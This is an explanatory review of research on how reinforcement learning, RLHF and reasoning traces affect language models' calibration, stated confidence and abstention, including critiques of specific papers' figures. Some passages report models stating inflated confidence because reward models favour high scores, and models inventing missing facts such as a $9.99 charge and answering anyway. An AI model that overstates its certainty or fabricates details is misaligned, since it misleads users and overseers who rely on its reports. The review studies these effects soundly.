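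*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) checks for collapse by counting the effective number of distinct valid solutions among a model's successful responses, calculated as the exponential of their entropy. Two equally common solutions give a value of 2, and a single dominant solution gives a value close to 1. Under this definition, moving probability from wrong responses to right ones is ordinary learning and not collapse, even though it makes the model's output less varied overall.

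Ma and colleagues also explain how concentration could lead to overconfidence on new questions. A network's scores change smoothly with its input, so extreme probabilities on a training question carry over to similar questions. But a tiny change in the question can affect whether an answer is right, so a model that is rightly certain on the training question may stay certain on a similar one where its answer is wrong. This explanation is plausible, and it doesn't depend on the claim about a single response, because it applies equally if the model is certain of the answer but varies its wording.

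### Ma and colleagues' training curves

Ma and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B became more overconfident as they trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems. On AIME24, a set of problems from a mathematics competition for American school students, they report that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, and PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

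The paper defines confidence as the plain product of token probabilities, but the curve can't show that product. The starting model's responses averaged about 1,030 tokens, so a product of 0.88 would require a typical token probability of 0.9999. Ma and colleagues write in the appendix only that the confidence aggregates token log-probabilities. They don't say so, but it is most likely the length-normalized version, as in *C$^2$GSPG*, which they cite for their measure and use as a baseline.

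If so, the curve shows how predictable the model's text was, token by token, over the entire solution. A rise from 0.88 to 0.98 is then very large. With average lengths of 1,030 tokens before training and 1,300 after, the chance of repeating a typical response word for word rose from about 1 in $10^{57}$ to about 1 in $10^{11}$. The model's output distribution became far more concentrated, but the model was still far from always giving the same response. A per-token average is also a poor estimate of the chance that the final answer is right. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that confidence scores derived from token log-probabilities were above 0.8 whether or not the answer was correct. On hard problems, a measure like that will show overconfidence in almost any model.

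The PCE figures also have problems. In the main results table, 0.312 and 0.362 are the token-based averages over five mathematics benchmarks, while the values for AIME24 alone are 0.431 and 0.505. The average PCE after GRPO, 0.362, is also higher than the average ECE, 0.248. This is impossible under the paper's formulas, because PCE adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so at least one of the two averages must have been calculated differently.

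The confidence curve doesn't fit the table either. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, however the responses are binned. On AIME24, the table gives the starting model an accuracy of 27.5% and an ECE of 0.461, so its average confidence can be at most 0.74. After GRPO, the limit is 0.80. The curve is well above these limits, at 0.88 before GRPO and 0.98 after, so it may come from the responses generated during training or from a different way of combining the tokens. Token-based ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 across the five benchmarks as accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The curves are good evidence that GRPO made the model's text more predictable, but they don't show whether its confidence moved further from its accuracy.

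## Confidence stated in words or numbers

Many commercial developers don't reveal token probabilities, but any user can ask a model to state its confidence, so studies of commercial models mostly rely on stated confidence. A reward for correctness alone changes stated confidence only as a side effect, so it is unclear from theory whether reinforcement learning with such a reward raises or lowers it, and experimental results seem to conflict.

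### How researchers ask for it

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 10 after its answer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask for a number between 0 and 100. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) offer ten phrases, each with a probability range, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). They count "Almost certain" as 95%.

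A model can be asked for its confidence together with its answer or in a second turn. Mei and colleagues also gave the reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws and rate its confidence in the first copy's answer. This improved calibration for DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini but made Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its answers with a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95.

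The format in which a model states its confidence can by itself change how well calibrated the model appears. Yoon and colleagues tested two models in three formats, using the same 1,000 questions from each of two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA (unambiguous factual questions). Both models derive from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. One is the ordinary instruction-tuned version, and the other is R1-Distill-Qwen, which DeepSeek trained to reproduce the long reasoning traces of its R1 model. The table gives ECE.

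| Format | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct | TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct | NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase with its range | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| Phrase alone | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.259 | 0.219 |
| Any number from 0 to 1 | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.374 | 0.380 |

When R1-Distill-Qwen states its confidence as a free number instead of a labelled range, its ECE on TriviaQA is more than four times as high, although its accuracy is practically the same (72.1% against 72.7%). On NonambigQA, its advantage over the ordinary model disappears. The free numbers are too high, but they separate right answers from wrong ones at least as well, since AUROC rises slightly on both sets.

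### Where the number comes from

A model produces a stated confidence such as "80%" the same way it produces an answer such as "Saturn", by sampling tokens. No part of the software copies the probability of "Saturn" into the reply. The stated percentage also has its own token probability. For example, after the same answer, a model might write "80%" with probability 0.6 and "90%" with probability 0.3.

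The network could still base the figure on the probabilities of its answer tokens. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, by altering the model's internal state and checking whether its stated confidence changed. They showed the model a TriviaQA question with its earlier answer and asked for one of the confidence phrases without any reasoning. Gemma did this reasonably well, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

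For each token it reads, a network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at every layer. Three tokens matter here:

- the colon just before the answer, whose activation produces the probabilities of the first answer token
- the line break just after the answer
- the colon just before the confidence phrase

Kumaran and colleagues found the direction in the activations that separates high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones, then shifted the activation of a single token along that direction. Shifting the line break token raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Shifting the colon before the confidence phrase did the same in layers 30 to 35. Shifting the colon before the answer had no effect, and neither did two other kinds of intervention on that token.

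They also transplanted the line-break activation from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer were unchanged. In another test, they cut the final colon off from the line break, and the stated digit changed in up to 21% of cases. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. They conclude that the network assesses the answer as soon as it has written it, before it reaches any request for a rating, and later retrieves that assessment.

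This assessment contains information beyond token probability. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. Token probability still predicted correctness slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75. Training could therefore sharpen a model's token probabilities without changing its stated confidence by a similar amount. But Kumaran and colleagues didn't compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, so their experiments show only that the two can differ.

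Most of these experiments left out the reasoning trace. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, the line break again carried confidence information, but removing that information from the line break had little effect. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the trace, whose tokens hold the same information and can be used instead. In such a model, the stated confidence depends on what the trace contains.

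Many models state confidence that is a poor guide to whether their answers are right, even though their activations may contain a better one. In an extreme example from *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to TriviaQA questions and was right on 57.2%. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely better than chance, while a simple classifier trained on the model's activations reached 0.837. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) attributes high stated confidence to a small set of components that produce it whether the answer is right or wrong. Altering only the ten most influential components improved calibration considerably. The paper covers only instruction-tuned models and leaves the comparison of pretrained, SFT and RLHF versions to future research. *LLMs Should Express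 Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) similarly finds that the signal exists before calibration training, and that the training improves a late step that turns it into a stated figure.

Cacioli also tried to repair that step with supervised fine-tuning. Each answer in the training examples had a confidence set by how many of ten samples were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. A filter in the original plan removed questions whose most common answer was wrong, so almost every remaining example showed 95%. After training, AUROC dropped to 0.509. Without the filter, AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model wrote 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Cacioli had registered only the first version in advance and calls the second exploratory. In both versions the model learned the distribution of confidence in its examples, so a model whose training text always sounds certain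 will probably learn to state certainty.

### After training on human preferences

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues studied models trained with RLHF. According to Cacioli's summary, the confidence these models state can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, but it is still overconfident when the prompt simply asks for a number. Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning worsened the calibration of answer letters in most of the model families they tested, so the advantage of stated confidence may be partly due to token probabilities getting worse.

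A prompt from that line of research that asks for several guesses, with a confidence for each, has since done less well. When Yoon and colleagues used it to get four guesses from each of four instruction-tuned models, ECE was higher than with their ordinary prompt for every model on both TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Mei and colleagues found that the choice of prompt made little difference to the reasoning models they tested.

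Leng and colleagues tested whether the reward models used in RLHF could cause overconfidence. They took pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and appended made-up confidence scores. In one test, they gave two copies of the better response different scores, one from 7 to 10 and the other from 0 to 3. ArmoRM, an open reward model, gave the more confident copy the higher reward in 2,884 of 2,973 cases. With two copies of the worse response, it did so in 2,598 of 2,972. When the better response had the low score and the worse one had the high score, ArmoRM ranked the better response first in only 41% of pairs, compared with 92% when neither had a score.

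A bias like this matters only if the model states its confidence during training. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO in two ways that help show this. The first used ordinary prompts, which don't ask for confidence. The second used the same biased reward model but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table shows accuracy and ECE for Llama3-8B on three of the six test sets, when the model answers without reasoning first.

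| Test set | After SFT | After PPO, ordinary prompts | After PPO, some prompts asking for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8% / 0.208 | 76.4% / 0.173 | 77.5% / 0.222 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.1% / 0.461 | 46.5% / 0.425 | 44.1% / 0.548 |
| Professional Knowledge | 48.0% / 0.431 | 50.5% / 0.408 | 50.1% / 0.495 |

In experiments by Leng and colleagues, ordinary PPO gave a lower ECE than SFT, meaning better calibration, in 13 of 24 comparisons across two models, six test sets and two ways of prompting. These results are more mixed than their statement that ordinary PPO degraded calibration. It lowered AUROC in 15 of the 24 comparisons, which is somewhat better evidence that it made stated confidence less informative.

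The effect is much clearer when the biased reward applies to the stated score itself. For Llama3-8B, ECE was then higher than after SFT in nine of twelve comparisons. On an object-counting test, accuracy was 0.503, ECE was 0.497 and AUROC was 0.5, as they would be if the model wrote 10 out of 10 after every answer. The effect on Mistral-7B was weaker. These results support the claim that RLHF strongly inflates stated confidence when the reward model scores the stated figure and favors high ones, which is narrower than the usual summary that RLHF makes models state too much confidence. Leng and colleagues also compared finished models on CommonsenseQA and found that the RLHF versions stated high scores more often than their SFT predecessors. However, a higher average score raises ECE only if accuracy doesn't rise as much.

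### Reasoning models against instruction-tuned models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with the instruction-tuned versions of the same networks, all with about 32 billion parameters. Every model received the same prompt, with instructions to solve the question, then assess its own confidence, then choose one of the ten phrases. Besides the two recall sets, the tests covered mathematical and non-mathematical questions from two hard multiple-choice benchmarks, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The recall sets are more useful for studying calibration, because reasoning hardly raises accuracy there and so can't lower ECE by raising accuracy.

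| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview (reasoning) | 73.8% | 0.052 | 0.795 | 47.0% | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
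| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

Every reasoning model in the table has a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than its counterpart, even where it is less accurate. GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA but better calibrated. Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence ranges, while R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers out more, though it seldom gave a confidence below 55%. The reasoning models were still clearly overconfident on NonambigQA, where they got about half the questions right.

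Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models were better on every metric in 33 of 36 combinations of model and test set. The count is 33 for the Brier score and AUROC, but 32 when ECE is included, because the full tables also show R1-Distill-Qwen with a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094).

The second problem is more serious. In the tables, two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical figures to three decimals on all six test sets, so one row is probably a copying error. It is most likely the Qwen3 row, because Qwen3's accuracy on TriviaQA is 74.2% in the other two formats and 76.8% here. If one row is wrong, 30 combinations of model and test set remain, and the reasoning models were better on every metric in 26 of them, which is still a strong result. The table above leaves out both rows.

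### What the trace contributes

To test whether the trace causes the improvement, Yoon and colleagues cut each trace off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each point. In most cases, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the trace went on. The instruction-tuned models generally showed no significant trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no reasoning. Extending finished traces by appending the word "Wait", so that the model would continue, didn't reliably improve calibration.

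They then edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen in three ways. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it cut alternatives, backtracking and anything else that didn't lead directly to the final answer. A third version left out R1-Distill-Qwen's explicit assessment of its own confidence. R1-Distill-Qwen then read the edited trace and stated its confidence.

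| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy barely changed in the three edited versions. Removing alternatives and backtracking raised ECE about as much as removing the whole trace, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that these behaviors matter most. But the edit also removes other text. In the example they print, a question about which country awards the Order of the Elephant, the shortened trace has lost its hedges and most of its length along with its alternatives. Some of the increase in ECE may therefore come from the missing hedges, since removing hedges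 alone also raises ECE. The experiment does show that stated confidence depends heavily on what the trace contains. When the trace shows no hesitation, the model states high confidence, even though the answer and its chance of being right have hardly changed.

Instruction-tuned models can get some of the same benefit without training. Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces into the prompt as examples, and all three instruction-tuned models they tried became better calibrated on both recall sets. GLM-4 improved the most, with its ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.150 to 0.029, the same level as GLM-Z1's.

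### Separating the trace from reinforcement learning

These results don't show that reinforcement learning improves stated confidence, because the comparison wasn't designed to test that. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, but did no reinforcement learning on the distilled model itself. The distilled model's advantage over Qwen2.5-Instruct comes from learning to write long traces, and supervised fine-tuning was enough to pass on that benefit.

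Skywork made OR1-Preview by training R1-Distill-Qwen further with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, so comparing the two models helps show the effect of that training. ECE was higher in OR1-Preview on TriviaQA (0.052, up from 0.042) and NonambigQA (0.219, up from 0.195). These increases could be due to chance, because when Yoon and colleagues redrew the test questions five times, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE had a standard deviation of 0.014 on TriviaQA and 0.021 on NonambigQA. On the four multiple-choice sets, ECE fell by between 0.009 and 0.059 while accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points. The additional reinforcement learning therefore had little effect on stated confidence beyond what the change in accuracy can explain.

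Qwen3 provides another way to separate the effect of the trace from that of training, because the same weights can answer with or without a trace. In the phrase-only format, where its figures aren't duplicates, thinking mode lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA.

Two studies from September 2026 report less favorable results for stated confidence in models trained with RLVR. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that after GRPO the stated figures cluster on a few values, which right and wrong answers share. The same happened after two methods that explicitly reward calibration. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models already state confidence within a narrow range before such training starts, so other values rarely appear during training. If a model writes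 "95%" nearly every time, a reward can't favor "60%" because "60%" almost never appears. Yaldiz and colleagues found the same obstacle in token probabilities.

### When more reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers

In apparent contradiction to Yoon and colleagues, Mei and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are overconfident and that more reasoning makes them more so. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five question sets. On the harder sets, the models mostly stated confidence above 85%, often for wrong answers as well.

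They found that reasoning models fall short of perfect calibration, but they did not test any instruction-tuned models. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones. Both findings can be true, and the ECE of around 0.2 that most of the reasoning models above had on NonambigQA is consistent with both.

The claim about more reasoning rests on two models with adjustable reasoning effort, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Averaged over the two, higher effort raised accuracy on GPQA by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. Calibration also improved with effort on average across all the question sets. But on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose more than accuracy did. Mei and colleagues also found that, on questions a model got wrong at every effort level, ECE rose from low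 to high effort by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

This last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. On questions that a model always gets wrong, accuracy is zero, so ECE equals the model's average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. At low effort it gets 60 right and states 60% confidence for every answer. At high effort it gets those 60 and 10 more right, and states 70% for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated both times, but on the 30 questions it missed both times, ECE has risen from 60% to 70%. The selection leaves out the questions that the extra reasoning fixed, which justify the higher confidence. A rise on this subset is worrying for users who receive those wrong answers, but it can't show that calibration got worse overall.

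The result on SimpleQA doesn't have this problem, because it covers the whole set. It also seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that calibration on factual questions improved as the trace went on. Yoon and colleagues interrupted a trace partway, when the model may still have been weighing alternatives, whereas Mei and colleagues compared finished traces written under different token budgets, in which the model had settled on an answer. A long trace that ends in a wrong answer may contain more arguments for that answer, and stated confidence follows the contents of the trace. This would explain why extra reasoning helps until the model has considered the alternatives and may hurt afterwards, though neither group tested this explanation.

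### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

One public benchmark supplies the calibration figures that most developers leave out. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very hard questions, written by experts and assembled by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The prompt asks each model for an answer and an estimate of its confidence. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that the published score is a root mean square (RMS) calibration error based on stated confidence:

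$$\mathrm{RMS\ error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this score is never lower than ECE computed with the same bins. Scale Labs' newer leaderboard page defines the score the same way. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results as of 1 May 2026. The last column below adds accuracy and calibration error, which gives an upper limit on the model's average stated confidence.

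| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77% | 82% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |

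The newer models have much lower calibration errors than the weakest ones, but mostly because they get more questions right. Claude Opus 4.7 and Nova Pro have calibration errors of 47% and 80%, but almost the same limit on average confidence, 83% and 84%. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is similar across bins, average confidence is close to the limit, and the two models state roughly the same confidence even though Claude Opus 4.7 is right eight times as often on this test.

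The choice of questions also makes every model look worse. The organizers accepted exact-answer questions only if several leading models of the time failed them. This removed the questions those models answered correctly with high confidence but kept their confident errors. Even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions would therefore look overconfident on these, although the effect should be weaker for models released later. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. An earlier version of the article *Humanity's Last Exam* notes that the research organization FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and that the benchmark's team partly confirmed this. If the key is wrong, a correct answer given with 95% confidence is counted as a confident error.

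These problems affect the level of the scores more than the comparison over time. In August 2025, the most accurate model in Scale AI's table got 25.3% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 50%. In May 2026, the most accurate model got 46.4% right and had an error of 51%. The lowest error in the 2025 table was 34%, from a model with 20.3% accuracy, and all eight models listed in May 2026 had higher errors.

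## Abstention as a sign of confidence

Whether a model answers or replies "I don't know" depends on its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and on the threshold above which answering is worthwhile. Abstention is therefore only partly a measure of confidence. Reinforcement learning can change the estimate or the threshold, and counting abstentions before and after training doesn't show which one changed.

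### The threshold for answering

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, subtracts $\lambda$ for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If the model's answer has a chance $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda$$

This is more than the 0 for abstaining exactly when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one ($\lambda = 1$), the threshold is 0.5. At $\lambda = 9$ it is 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses the rule in reverse. To train a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above $p$, a developer sets $\lambda = p/(1-p)$.

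A plain correctness reward has $\lambda = 0$ and therefore a threshold of 0, so it never favors abstention. A developer can also reward abstention directly with an amount $a$, which makes the threshold $(a+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$.

Suppose several models with the same knowledge face the same 100 questions. Each model has a 0.9 chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 0.6 on each of another 30 and 0.2 on each of the last 30, and it estimates these chances exactly. The models differ only in their confidence thresholds for abstaining.

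| Threshold | Abstentions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 54 | 16 | 77% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 36 | 4 | 90% |

The model with a threshold of 0.7 abstains twice as often as the one with 0.5, although the two have the same knowledge. If training with a correctness reward lowered a threshold from 0.5 to 0, abstentions would drop from 30 to none without any change in the model's estimates. If the threshold instead stayed at 0.5 but the model began to overestimate its chances on the hardest 30 questions, it would also answer everything. Both changes would produce 60 right and 40 wrong answers, but only the second would make the model overconfident.

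Real models come close to this thought experiment when only the prompt changes. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini abstained on 3% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 0.1% and Llama 3 8B on 4%. When the prompt asked them to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the figures rose to 71%, 30% and 99.8%, although the weights, and so the facts stored in them, were the same.

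Zong and colleagues then asked for a best guess after every abstention, so that they could subtract the share of right answers that a model withheld from the share of wrong answers that it withheld. The score is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, and 0 if abstention is unrelated to correctness. Llama scored 0.006 because it withheld nearly everything, and GPT-5 mini scored 0.345. This score is a better measure of behavioral calibration than the abstention rate, since a model can't raise it just by abstaining more.

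The same study shows that models don't follow the threshold formula closely when a prompt announces the payoffs. With 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, the threshold should be 0.7. Raising the penalty to 100 should move it to 0.994, but GPT-5 mini withheld 47% of its errors with a penalty of 100 and 48% with a penalty of 1. It withheld 78% when the payoff for abstaining was raised to 40, but a model that maximized the announced payoff would then never have answered.

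### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

"I don't know" is a sensible reply both to unanswerable questions and to answerable ones that the model is unlikely to get right, but abstention indicates low confidence in an answer only when the question is answerable. For example, an owner says that a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for her dog and asks how much to give. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight, and a model that declines may be quite certain that something is missing. Answerable questions that the model is unlikely to get right include obscure dates and very hard mathematics problems.

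Correctness rewards also treat the two kinds differently. On a hard but answerable question, guessing earns more on average than abstaining. On an unanswerable one, a checker without a reference answer can't reward any reply, so guessing and abstaining both earn 0. Training sets for RLVR usually contain only problems with known answers. If such training makes a model answer unanswerable questions more often, the tendency to guess must have carried over from answerable ones.

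### Refusal before and after reinforcement fine-tuning

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found such an effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

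The tests of refusal used three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP contains mathematical word problems, SelfAware contains factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and the third set contains competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered to remove or contradict essential information. Refusal rates dropped for every model. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% after. Some refusal rates fell by more than 80% in relative terms, but the absolute changes are smaller because the models refused few questions to begin with.

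Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered, unanswerable ones and rewarded refusal on those. The table gives results for plain training, then for training with the 10% mixture. Refusal rates should be high in the first two columns and accuracy in the last two.

| Model | Refusal, UMWP | Refusal, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
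| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 90% / 88% | 55% / 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 90% / 85% | 57% / 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 80% / 80% | 57% / 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 83% / 79% | 15% / 12% |

Refusal rates rose greatly for three of the four models. The smallest model's rate did not rise much until the mixture reached 30%. Accuracy mostly fell by a few points, though it fell more on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems.

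The reward that Shi and colleagues use trains a model to detect flawed questions but not to admit that a sound question is too hard. Let $u$ be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and $q$ the chance that the model's answer is right. The expected reward is $u$ for refusing and $q$ for answering, so refusing is better when $u > q$. On a problem that is certainly solvable, $u$ is 0 and refusing is never better, however hard the problem is. The reward therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the mixture taught the models to reason about uncertainty and the limits of their knowledge.

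The result on SelfAware also lacks a control, because every answerable test set covers mathematics or physics and the factual set contains only unanswerable questions. A model that refused every factual question would score 100% on it. In the paper's own check, about 87% of o3-mini's alterations were sound, so some of the rewarded refusals were probably replies to solvable problems.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried a similar mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions on search agents, which look up information before answering. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia for questions that require several facts, then tested it on answerable questions. Some runs began with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from a stronger model (a "cold start" in the paper). In these runs, even when 30% of the training questions were unanswerable,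 the agent refused only 1.8% of the test questions and answered about 43% of the test questions incorrectly. Without the supervised stage, the same mixture produced 52.2% refusals and reduced the share of right answers from 47.2% to 30.5%. Learning to refuse unanswerable questions did not reliably make the agent abstain on answerable ones that it would get wrong.

### Abstention in reasoning models

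Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sort these into six overlapping kinds:

- questions whose answer nobody knows
- questions with a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training data ends
- subjective questions
- questions that omit a necessary fact
- questions whose intent is unclear

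Abstention here includes any reply that avoids a definite answer, even one that adds caveats or answers only part of the question. A Llama model judges the replies, and its judgments matched human labels in 88% of a sample. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from. The comparisons were DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. Like R1-Distill-Qwen, both reasoning models learned to write reasoning traces through supervised fine-tuning, so the result isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

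The study has more direct evidence from Tülu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and then DPO improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the last stage, PPO with verifiable rewards for mathematics and instruction-following, reduced it. On questions that omit a necessary fact, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

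Kirichenko and colleagues also cut off s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning raised accuracy, while abstention on flawed mathematics problems stayed the same or fell. For OpenAI's o1, they varied the effort setting instead and got mixed results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares six pairs of reasoning and instruction-tuned models and likewise finds a larger gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning models. The reasoning models' traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

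These results concern questions that nobody should answer as posed. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which uses AbstentionBench in its evaluation, notes that the benchmark doesn't distinguish these from questions that have an answer the model can't find. A lower score is therefore weak evidence that a model has become overconfident about its answers. Part of the decline may also come from a higher threshold for abstaining, since a system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models.

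### Recognizing a flawed question and answering it anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues noticed that reasoning traces often expressed doubt before a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in five reasoning models, using 1,000 altered problems from Shi and colleagues' set. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models correctly abstained on between 17% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) and 54% (Qwen3-14B) of a test sample. When they failed, they either invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or reasoned in circles until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

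Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces at intermediate points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the circular traces, the model correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these points. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's internal activations to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time.

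The probes show that the activations contain information about whether a problem is solvable. They don't show that the model concluded a problem was unanswerable and then ignored that conclusion, which is what the paper's title suggests. The model gave "I don't know" a lower probability before failures than before successes, so its recognition of the flaw may have been weaker when it failed. Another test asked the model to explain why the question was unanswerable, which told it the answer.

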